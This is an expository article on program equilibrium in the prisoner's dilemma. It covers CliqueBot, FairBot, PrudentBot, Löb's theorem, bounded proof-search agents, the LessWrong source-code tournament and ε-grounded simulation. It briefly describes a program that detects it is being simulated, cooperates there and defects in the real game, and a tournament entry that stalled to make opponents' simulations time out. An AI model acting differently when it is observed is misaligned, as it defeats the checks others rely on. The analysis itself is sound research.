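Hofstadter's friends had to guess how the others would reason. Howard removed the guesswork by replacing people with computer programs and letting each program read the other's text before choosing. He credits the idea to Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number encodes a text, here the player's program, as a single number.

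This kind of game is now known as a program game. It goes like this:

1. Each player submits a program without seeing the other's.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program and outputs either C or D.
3. The players get the payoffs that the common table gives for those two letters.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by changing only their own. The simplest programs ignore what they read. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, because neither player can get more than 1 against such a program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that equilibria of the original game always carry over in this way. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium when programs can read each other,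 but other equilibria become possible.

### The program and the proof

Cooperation is an equilibrium when both players use a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of its own copies.

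Suppose Bob submits CliqueBot, and Alice is deciding what to submit.

- If she submits CliqueBot too, both programs find a match and cooperate, and she gets 3.
- If she submits a different program that defects against Bob's, both programs defect and she gets 1.
- If she submits a different program that cooperates with Bob's, she gets 0.

Neither Alice nor Bob can get more than 1 by deviating, so two CliqueBots are an equilibrium in which both players get 3. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved this as Theorem 1 of *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

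The table shows your payoff when you submit the program on the left.

| Your program | Against CliqueBot | Against always defect | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Against these three opponents, CliqueBot does better than always defecting when it meets its copy and no worse otherwise. If these are the only possible opponents, any chance of meeting a copy is therefore reason enough to submit it. Unlike a superrational player, CliqueBot never risks cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. LaVictoire and colleagues call such programs unexploitable.

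No program, including CliqueBot, is the best choice against every possible opponent. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with one particular always-defect program. Against that opponent, the always-defect program would get 4 and CliqueBot would get 1.

Howard imagined a tournament with five copies of CliqueBot, which he called MIRROR, and five programs that always defect. With the common payoffs, each defector would get 9 from its nine games and each CliqueBot would get 17. A few defectors joining a large population of CliqueBots would get 1 per game, while the CliqueBots would get 3 per game with one another.

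CliqueBot defects against unconditional cooperators too, so its defections are not a response to defection. It only checks whether two texts match.

### How a program can check for its own text

CliqueBot has to compare the other program's text with its own. It can't do this by storing a complete copy of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself.

Howard's solution is to store only half of the program's text. His program consists of a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It tests another text by checking that the first part matches the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks, so only an exact copy passes.

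He also printed a working 37-line version in the programming language BASIC. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen repeat them as stored data with the word DATA in front, and the last line is END. The program goes through its stored lines twice. It first compares them with the other program's instructions, then adds DATA to the front of each and compares them with the other program's data lines.

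Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine. A program doesn't need this trick if the rules of the game give it access to its own text. Tennenholtz's programming language has names for the submitted texts, so his program can begin "IF P1 = P2". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives every program its own text as an input.

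### Who found it

Oesterheld traces CliqueBot to four works, including an unpublished 1984 article by the economist R. Preston McAfee. Howard found the program independently and learned of McAfee's article just before his own paper went to press in 1988. The economist Ariel Rubinstein presented CliqueBot in a 1998 book, following Howard's construction.

Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He was thinking of software agents that act for people online, such as those that bid on eBay. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz also proved folk theorems about what programs can achieve in other games.

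Before McAfee, J. Graaskamp had entered a program in Axelrod's tournaments that tried to recognise a copy of itself. It had to judge from the other program's first 56 moves, so its method could not work in a game played once.

### Two levels of choice

In a program game, each player submits a program that chooses an action for them. Alice's choice of program affects what Bob's program does, because Bob's program reads hers. A causal decision theorist who expects Bob to submit CliqueBot therefore has a reason to submit CliqueBot too, since doing so earns 3 rather than 1. Hofstadter's friends had no such influence on each other, so his argument works only if similarity is a reason to cooperate even when one person's choice doesn't affect another's.

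The dominance argument still holds for actions. When two CliqueBots meet, either would get 4 instead of 3 if it defected while the other cooperated. But Alice can't get the 4 by submitting a program that defects, because its text would differ from CliqueBot's and the other program would defect too.

CliqueBot follows a hard-coded rule, as the podcaster Daniel Filan points out in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), and doesn't weigh payoffs itself. That leaves all the strategic reasoning to the designers. Alice gains from submitting CliqueBot only if Bob submits the same text, but he might submit a program that always defects.

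Talking beforehand helps much more here than in the ordinary dilemma. If two people promise to cooperate in the ordinary game, each can gain 1 by breaking the promise. If Alice and Bob agree on a program and each expects the other to submit it, each loses at least 2 by submitting anything else, so neither needs to worry that the other will be tempted to break the agreement.

Howard also considers an objection like Binmore's, that two copies of one program are a single player. He replies that the programs could share and compare only their subroutine for the prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise be quite different. He also describes two programs, P and Q, that recognise and cooperate with each other but don't recognise their own copies. This answers the objection well, because P and Q cooperate without being copies at all.

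### What the equilibrium assumes

**The programs are truly readable.** Bob's program has to read the program that Alice is actually running. If she could show his program CliqueBot while running one that always defects, she would get 4. LaVictoire and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of the setup, and they think people's ability to read each other resembles it only very slightly.

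**The programs are fixed once submitted**, so submitting one is a commitment. If Alice could replace her program after Bob's had read it, she would again get 4. Duclaux and colleagues also count company bylaws and government constitutions as programs, but people can amend these, so they fit the model only if nobody can change them between the reading and the action. Repeated games don't need this assumption, because the prospect of punishment can keep players cooperating even though they can reconsider in every round.

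CliqueBot always halts because it only compares two finite texts. Other programs might run forever, for instance if each simulates the other, and then the payoff table doesn't apply. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by using a language without loops. Howard suggests a time limit, and Oesterheld allows a program that never halts to count as defecting.

### How easily it breaks

Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to his program, with matching spaces in the stored data, produces a program that works just as well but no longer matches the original. The two versions would defect against each other. Oesterheld gave Filan another example, in which one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Both players want the same thing, but their programs are worded differently, so both defect and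 get a payoff of 1.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs also fail to match if one is in C++ and the other in Python. The inventors' own programs would have defected against each other, according to LaVictoire and colleagues, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee used the language of recursion theory, a branch of mathematical logic.

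Suppose there are *k* equally natural ways to write CliqueBot and each player picks one at random. They match with probability 1/*k*, so each player's expected payoff is 1 + 2/*k*. With ten versions, the expected payoff is 1.2, barely more than the payoff from mutual defection.

One remedy is to give the program a list of other programs to cooperate with. But each program on the list has to cooperate in return, so the designers have to know about each other's programs in advance. The economist Mikio Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that recognises a family of similar programs, including itself.

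Checking for a simpler sign of likeness than an exact match is risky. Howard compares his program to the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with that label. A mutant with the label but not the helpfulness can exploit them. CliqueBot is safe from such mutants because the label it checks for is the entire program.

### Conditions on behaviour instead of text

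van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, looked for a less strict test. An obvious idea is to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way as yours, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. Strictly comparing behaviour wouldn't even help with the reordered condition. As Filan notes, those two programs really do behave differently, since each cooperates only with its own text.

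Van der Hoek and colleagues instead let each player state a condition on what the players do, such as "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate". They call an outcome coherent if every player's action agrees with that player's condition. Payoffs play no part in this definition. Depending on the conditions, a single prisoner's dilemma can have anywhere from zero to four coherent outcomes:

| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
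|---|---|---|
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |
| (always cooperates) | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Both cooperate | At least one cooperates | Both cooperate, both defect, or only player 2 cooperates |
| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | All four |

In the first row, assuming either action for player 2 leads to a contradiction. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 must cooperate, so player 2 must defect. If player 2 defects, player 1 must defect, so player 2 must cooperate.

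This approach solves the problem of wording, because replacing a condition with an equivalent one doesn't change the coherent outcomes. It also ensures that a player who cooperates exactly when the other does can't end up with 0. But when both players use that condition, as in the third row, mutual defection is just as coherent as mutual cooperation.

LaVictoire and colleagues object that a method with several answers, or none, doesn't give the players an algorithm. Van der Hoek and colleagues had already noted the parallel with Nash equilibrium: a game can also have several equilibria, or none if players can't randomise. That is a fair defence of coherence as a way to analyse games, but it doesn't help a program that has to output one letter. Programs that search for a proof that the other will cooperate can settle the third case in favour of cooperation.

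### The LessWrong tournament

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which programs could read each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme, and every program played every other program once. A program had ten seconds to return C or D. If it failed, it received the score it would have received for cooperating, and its opponent received the score for playing against a defector. The program with the highest total won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

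The tournament had 21 entries. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy's program won with 39 points, and the next two had 38 and 36. All three ignored the other program's code and chose at random, with the winner defecting about 80% of the time and the other two half the time.

They were also lucky. When a reader ran the tournament another hundred times, Sy's program came third on average, and the two that chose with even odds came sixth and seventh. An entry by Quinn had the best average score. It cooperated with three programs that always cooperated and defected against everything else. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so that any program that tried to run it twice would run out of time. An entry by selbram came second. It had defected against everyone in the original tournament, although its author had designed it to copy what its opponents did, after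 some checks, and had expected much more mutual cooperation.

Some entries relied on surface features of their opponent's code. The entry that came last, both originally and on average, cooperated with selbram's program because its code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a simple program that always defects, because such a program contains none of the words "quine", "eval" or "thread". Oesterheld remembers many entries like this, and a winner that contained the right words but defected anyway. His description of the winner fits selbram's program better than the program that actually won. Several entries ran their opponent's code to see what it would do.

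The tournament is poor evidence about CliqueBot because the rules gave it almost no chance to cooperate. Each person could enter only one program, entrants could not copy each other's code, and no program played against itself. A CliqueBot would almost certainly have defected in every game, though judging by selbram's average score, it might still have done well. The single prize also gave entrants a reason to lower other people's scores, as Quinn's delay did.

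Filan took part in a later contest on the prediction-market site Manifold, where each person could submit up to three short programs. Many entrants wrote programs that cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a string meaning "I will cooperate with you". Filan thought this didn't quite make sense but was better than nothing for people who couldn't write a more sophisticated program. This check has the same weakness as a green beard, because a program that always defects can contain the string too.

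## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

If a program could work out what its opponent will do, instead of comparing texts as CliqueBot does, the opponent's wording wouldn't matter. The simplest such program is FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Vladimir Slepnev first showed, in an unpublished draft, that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues published his proof and built a larger family of programs on the same idea.

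FairBot looks for proofs in a formal system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, called Gödel numbers, so a statement about numbers can also describe what a program does or which statements have proofs. Checking a proof is mechanical, so FairBot can go through every possible text in order and check whether each one is the proof it needs.

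### Why two FairBots seem caught in a circle

Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a FairBot. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. A proof about Bob's program would apparently have to contain a proof about Alice's, which would have to contain a proof about Bob's, and so on forever. Two programs that ran each other to determine whether the other cooperates would get stuck in this way and never halt.

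Mutual cooperation and mutual defection also look equally consistent. If each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, both cooperate and the proofs are correct. If neither finds a proof, both defect, so there was no correct proof to find. Van der Hoek and colleagues had found the same ambiguity in players who cooperate exactly when the other does.

Two FairBots cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report putting a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members over several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% incorrectly guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

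### Löb's theorem

Write ⊢ φ for "PA proves φ", and □φ for the statement, expressed inside PA, that φ has a proof in PA. You might expect PA to prove □φ → φ for every φ, since this says only that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. Löb's theorem says that PA proves this only when it can prove φ itself:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

In other words, if you can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true, then you can prove φ.

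For example, let φ be "0 = 1". Then □φ → φ means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then φ", and assume that PA proves □φ → φ.

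1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking that proof is a mechanical calculation, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Together the two give a proof of φ. So □Ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, □φ → φ. So □Ψ → φ.
3. This is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 1 and 2 are a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and φ follows by step 2.

PA can carry out every step, and the chain of proofs about proofs stops after a few lines. Critch and colleagues compare the theorem to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. FairBot's cooperation is similar because a proof that FairBot will cooperate causes it to cooperate.

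### The proof of cooperation, line by line

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit the same FairBot program, and let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". A proof of φ makes FairBot cooperate, so □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. CliqueBot already cooperates with exact copies of itself, so the more useful case is two FairBots written differently, which Barasz and colleagues treat separately. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

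| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B, and □B → A | Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does |
| 2 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | From line 1 |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of two statements together yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | From lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A and B | Löb's theorem, applied to line 4 |

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each program's search eventually finds a proof, so both cooperate, and Alice and Bob get 3 each. The programs cannot both defect, because that could happen only if no such proof existed.

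The argument depends only on what the programs do, so one can be written in C++ and the other in Python. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share enough to support the argument's five lines. Oesterheld has shown that proof-searching programs can also cooperate with programs that simulate their opponents.

Oesterheld described to Filan a variant that is easier to follow. It cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it plays its own copy, both halves of the statement are the same claim, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues use the theorem to show that this variant also cooperates with FairBot-like programs.

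### What FairBot is safe from, and what it wastes

FairBot is unexploitable. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if PA proves only true statements, the opponent does cooperate. So no program can get 4 against FairBot. The most it can get is 3, which is what a second FairBot gets, so two FairBots are a program equilibrium. Their designers don't have to agree on a program text, as the designers of two CliqueBots do.

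FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, since it is easy to prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. CooperateBot cooperates whatever FairBot does, so the degree of dependence in the one-third rule is zero, and FairBot gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues repair this with PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

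- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 4. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot can cooperate with FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents, the programs they study, can't treat FairBot and CooperateBot differently without some check like the one on DefectBot, which involves a program that isn't playing. A modal agent's choice depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, towards itself and towards simpler modal agents. Suppose that your program provably cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with your program. If your program checks only how its opponent treats it, it gets the same result for both and has to treat them alike.

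PrudentBot also needs a stronger formal system than PA to check whether its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires ruling out that PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates". PA cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this test in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both tests, it could never confirm that FairBot defects against DefectBot. It would then defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

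The table shows what the program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If each program played all five, including a copy of itself, PrudentBot would total 12, FairBot 11, CliqueBot 10, DefectBot 8 and CooperateBot 6. PrudentBot gets the highest payoff of the five against every opponent except CliqueBot, against which only another CliqueBot can get 3.

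### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

Some readers credit FairBot for cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly example. You have a cold and would rather stay at home than infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus as a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to go out and spread it in return.

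Oesterheld is less sure, because it matters where the opponent came from. He agrees that you shouldn't cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it. But a person who submits CooperateBot may have chosen at random between it and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 3 against either program. PrudentBot gets 4 against CooperateBot and 1 against the other, so it does better than FairBot only if the chance of meeting CooperateBot is above two thirds. By the same one-third rule, exploiting the opponent is better unless there is at least a one-third chance that its cooperation depends on yours.

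Oesterheld also finds PrudentBot's test "hacky". The test is meant to show whether an opponent would still cooperate with PrudentBot if PrudentBot defected, but the opponent's treatment of DefectBot is only a rough guide to that. The test works well against the opponents in the table, but a designer who expects cleverer opponents has less reason to rely on it.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search never ends if there is no proof to find, but a real program has to stop at some point. Critch and colleagues therefore study a program that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program will cooperate. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its counterpart is CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Later work calls them DupocBot and CupodBot.

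The limit on proof length can change the outcome. If CupodBot's limit is ten characters when it plays DefectBot, no proof that DefectBot will defect is short enough, so CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof, defects and gets 1.

Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and that proof might be too long for the program to find. Andrew Critch proved a version that limits the proof's length. In this version, □ₖφ means "φ has a proof of at most *k* characters", and *p*[*k*] is a statement about the number *k*. If the formal system proves that □ₖ*p*[*k*] → *p*[*k*] for every *k* above some threshold, then *p*[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* characters whenever *k* is large enough.

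Now let *p*[*k*] be "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". A proof of *p*[*k*] within the limit makes DupocBot cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds, and two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate. The theorem works because the proofs it relies on grow much more slowly than *k*. They have to include *k*, but writing *k* takes only as many characters as it has digits. The two DupocBots can have different limits, provided both are large enough.

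The time needed to find the proof is a bigger problem than the proof's length. If a program tries every text in alphabetical order, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. A program could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first, and two programs that did so would finish in a fraction of a second. But a prepared proof works only with opponents built roughly as its author expected, so speeding up the search this way brings back some of the need for coordination that FairBot was meant to remove.

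With a limited search, DupocBot can also defect against a program that cooperates with it, for instance because the program's code is too tangled for a short proof. DupocBot defects by default and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Its defection here isn't retaliation, since the other program hasn't defected and DupocBot hasn't observed anything it did.

### Why the program must look for a proof of cooperation

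CupodBot defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. Critch and colleagues prove that two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other, although many readers expect CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DupocBot. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, so by the same theorem such a proof exists and both copies find it.

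Oesterheld explained the reason to Filan by labeling the actions A and B. If each of two programs outputs A when it can prove that the other outputs A, and outputs B otherwise, then both output A, whatever A stands for. The proof doesn't depend on which action has the higher payoff, so the designer has to choose cooperation as the action that the program tries to prove its opponent will take.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

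Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would exploit CupodBot, but they couldn't prove it and listed it as an open problem. Each program is the other with the letters C and D exchanged, which suggests that they make opposite choices. But exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof checker, so no one could rule out that facts about C had shorter proofs than the matching facts about D.

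In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem for a formal system that they designed to be symmetric between the two letters. Both programs have the same limit, and the argument runs as follows:

1. The system is PA with two extra symbols for the actions C and D. An axiom says that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which.
2. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
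3. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Exchanging the letters turns each program into the other, so this statement becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot is trying to prove. Either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false, and the system proves only true statements.
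5. So both searches fail, and each program takes its default action. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Step 3 takes some care, because the statements refer to programs by number and exchanging letters doesn't change an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues solve this problem by building the programs' names from the action symbols.

When the two programs play each other, DupocBot gets 4 and CupodBot gets 0, whatever their shared limit. A designer choosing between them should submit DupocBot. With a large limit, it earns 3 against a DupocBot and 4 against a CupodBot, while CupodBot would earn 0 and 1 against the same opponents.

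Duclaux and colleagues checked this and their other results in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months to write. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but this doesn't make it less reliable, because Lean checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. Twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program with its own copy, and Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of them.

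The other nine depend on an open question in logic. Sometimes one program can prove what another will do only by proving that the other's search for a proof fails. Such a proof may be longer than the limit on the search, and nobody knows by how much. The same question arises for PrudentBot when its proofs are limited, because it has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof about DefectBot fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that a limited PrudentBot can be built, but it is still unknown whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or even with a copy of itself.

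They also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful programs became more common. Their payoffs are those of the common table with 1 subtracted from each, which doesn't affect which programs do better. All 1,000 random starting mixtures ended in full cooperation, and DupocBot survived in every one. When they added two programs that each single out one proof-searching program to defect against, 97.5% of mixtures ended in full cooperation. These results depend on which programs they included, but they show how DupocBot can protect other cooperators. In a population of two thirds CooperateBots and one third DupocBots, a DefectBot would average (2 × 4 + 1)/3 = 3 in the payoffs of the common table, the same as everyone else, so it would gain nothing by joining.

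### Designs that surprise their designers

Experts can also misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. The rule looks like a sensible precaution, and they wrongly state in an exercise marked "easy" that the program cooperates with CooperateBot.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, the program defects against every opponent. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If the program defects, the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is therefore true, whatever the opponent does. So a proof that the program defects leads to a proof of the statement, which makes the program defect. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the statement exists for every opponent.

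Critch and colleagues consider institutions that can read each other's rules, as well as software. They imagine two institutions whose rules and culture lead each to cooperate once it knows that the other will. Representatives inspect both institutions and sign a "cooperative affidavit", in which they predict that both will cooperate and explain that reading the affidavit will give each the knowledge it needs to do so. The affidavit is circular in the same way as cooperation between two FairBots. Unlike a contract, it provides no means of enforcement, so the institutions would be cooperating without deterrence.

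They also describe the opposite case, in which two institutions cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If the institutions become more open with each other, a prediction of defection can become self-fulfilling, as it does with two CupodBots. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to change their rules first, so that each cooperates when it has evidence that the other will.

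The advice is plausible, but the theorems give it limited support. The affidavit is modelled on a simpler proof of Löb's theorem that refers directly to itself, and Critch and colleagues only conjecture that such a proof is possible. Company rules are also rarely precise enough to prove anything from. Barasz and colleagues thought that governments and corporations might resemble their programs more closely than individual people do, but they did not think it was straightforward to apply their results to either.

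### Opponents that no proof can handle

Even among modal agents, no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two modal agents that ever behave differently, a third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Their example, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot scores 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot score 1. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally, which is a fair reason not to design agents around it.

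Cooperation can also fail with more ordinary opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly slow versions of FairBot, each of which takes a stronger formal system to predict. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with versions that are slow enough.

A small change to FairBot can also make it exploitable. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Every modal agent treats JustBot and FairBot the same way, because the two always behave alike. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text gets 4 against JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates. FairBot is safe because it looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, which requires its code to refer to its own text.

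*Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept, and the programs it covers are tiny. Duclaux and colleagues say that even their programs would take impractically long to run, so they proved what the programs would do instead of running them. The approach is much further from being practical for large neural networks, including language models. When Oesterheld asked Filan which programs one can prove things about in practice, Filan replied that he thinks of the proofs as standing in for well-founded beliefs, and hopes something like Löb's theorem holds for those too.

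Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two copies with a large enough limit on proof length both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.9 and their random choices are independent, both cooperate 81% of the time and each earns 2.8 on average. So the opponent's behaviour doesn't have to be certain. But the program still has to prove a statement about probabilities, and nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network. Running the network to see what it does is much easier.

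## Programs that run the other program before choosing

A program could run its opponent and copy the result instead of searching for a proof as FairBot does. But if both players submit such a program, Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, which runs Bob's again, and neither ever returns a letter. Copying works only if the other player submits a program that does something else. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, if Alice could submit a copying program first and Bob had to respond to it, Bob would do best with a program that cooperates, and both would get 3.

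### The ε-grounded FairBot

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired the loop by adding a small probability, ε, of not looking at the opponent at all. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two instructions:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and return whatever it returns.

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε at 0.1. Each time the program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. One run might go like this:

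- Alice's program draws 0.62, so it runs Bob's.
- The simulated copy of Bob's program draws 0.35, so it runs Alice's.
- The simulated copy of Alice's program draws 0.04, so it cooperates.
- Bob's simulated program copies that and returns C, and Alice's real program copies it in turn. Alice cooperates.

Bob's real program does the same thing separately, with its own random numbers, and may stop after more or fewer steps. It also returns C, because every chain of simulations ends with a program that cooperates without simulating anything, and each earlier program returns the result of the one it simulated.

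The chance that a chain contains at least *n* simulations is (1 − ε)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. So the programs halt with probability 1, although no fixed number of steps is always enough. A chain has exactly *n* simulations with probability ε(1 − ε)^*n*. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01.

### How much copying is enough

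Suppose Bob submits the ε-grounded FairBot and Alice submits a program that cooperates with it with probability *x*. Bob's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*. With the common payoffs, cooperating costs Alice 1 and Bob's cooperation gives her 3, so on average she gets

1 − *x* + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*x*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*x*.

Alice's expected payoff rises with *x* as long as ε is below two thirds, so she should submit a program that always cooperates with Bob's. At exactly two thirds, she gets 3 whatever she does. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore an equilibrium when the probability that each copies its opponent, 1 − ε, is at least one third. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives the same bound.

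This result is an instance of the one-third rule. Bob's program is certain to cooperate if Alice's does and cooperates with probability ε if hers defects, so the degree of dependence is 1 − ε. A threshold of one third also appears in *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), where players adjust numerical settings instead of writing programs. With the common payoffs, and starting from even odds, selfish learning moves towards cooperation once the other player's setting affects your behaviour more than one third as much as your own does.

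The calculation assumes that Alice's program is as likely to cooperate in Bob's simulation as in the real game. This is reasonable in a program game because her program receives the same input both times, the text of Bob's program. If her program could detect simulation, it could cooperate whenever Bob's program ran it and defect in the real game, and Alice would get 4.

Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded version is slightly exploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects. A smaller ε makes this happen less often but makes the simulations longer.

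| ε | Average simulations against a copy | DefectBot's payoff against it | Its payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

### A repeated game in simulation

The ε-grounded FairBot closely resembles tit for tat. It cooperates outright where tit for tat makes its first move, and it copies the simulated opponent where tit for tat copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation is like round one, the program that called it is like round two, and the real game is the last round. No program can detect how many rounds come after its own, just as players in the repeated game don't know which round will be the last.

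In this comparison, 1 − ε corresponds to the discount factor δ, and the payoffs match exactly after scaling. In a repeated game with δ at 0.9, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 once and then 1 per round, a total of 4 + 0.9/0.1 = 13. Multiplying by 0.1, the chance that any given round is the last, gives 1.3, DefectBot's payoff in the table when ε is 0.1. Cooperating throughout is worth 30 in the repeated game and 3 here.

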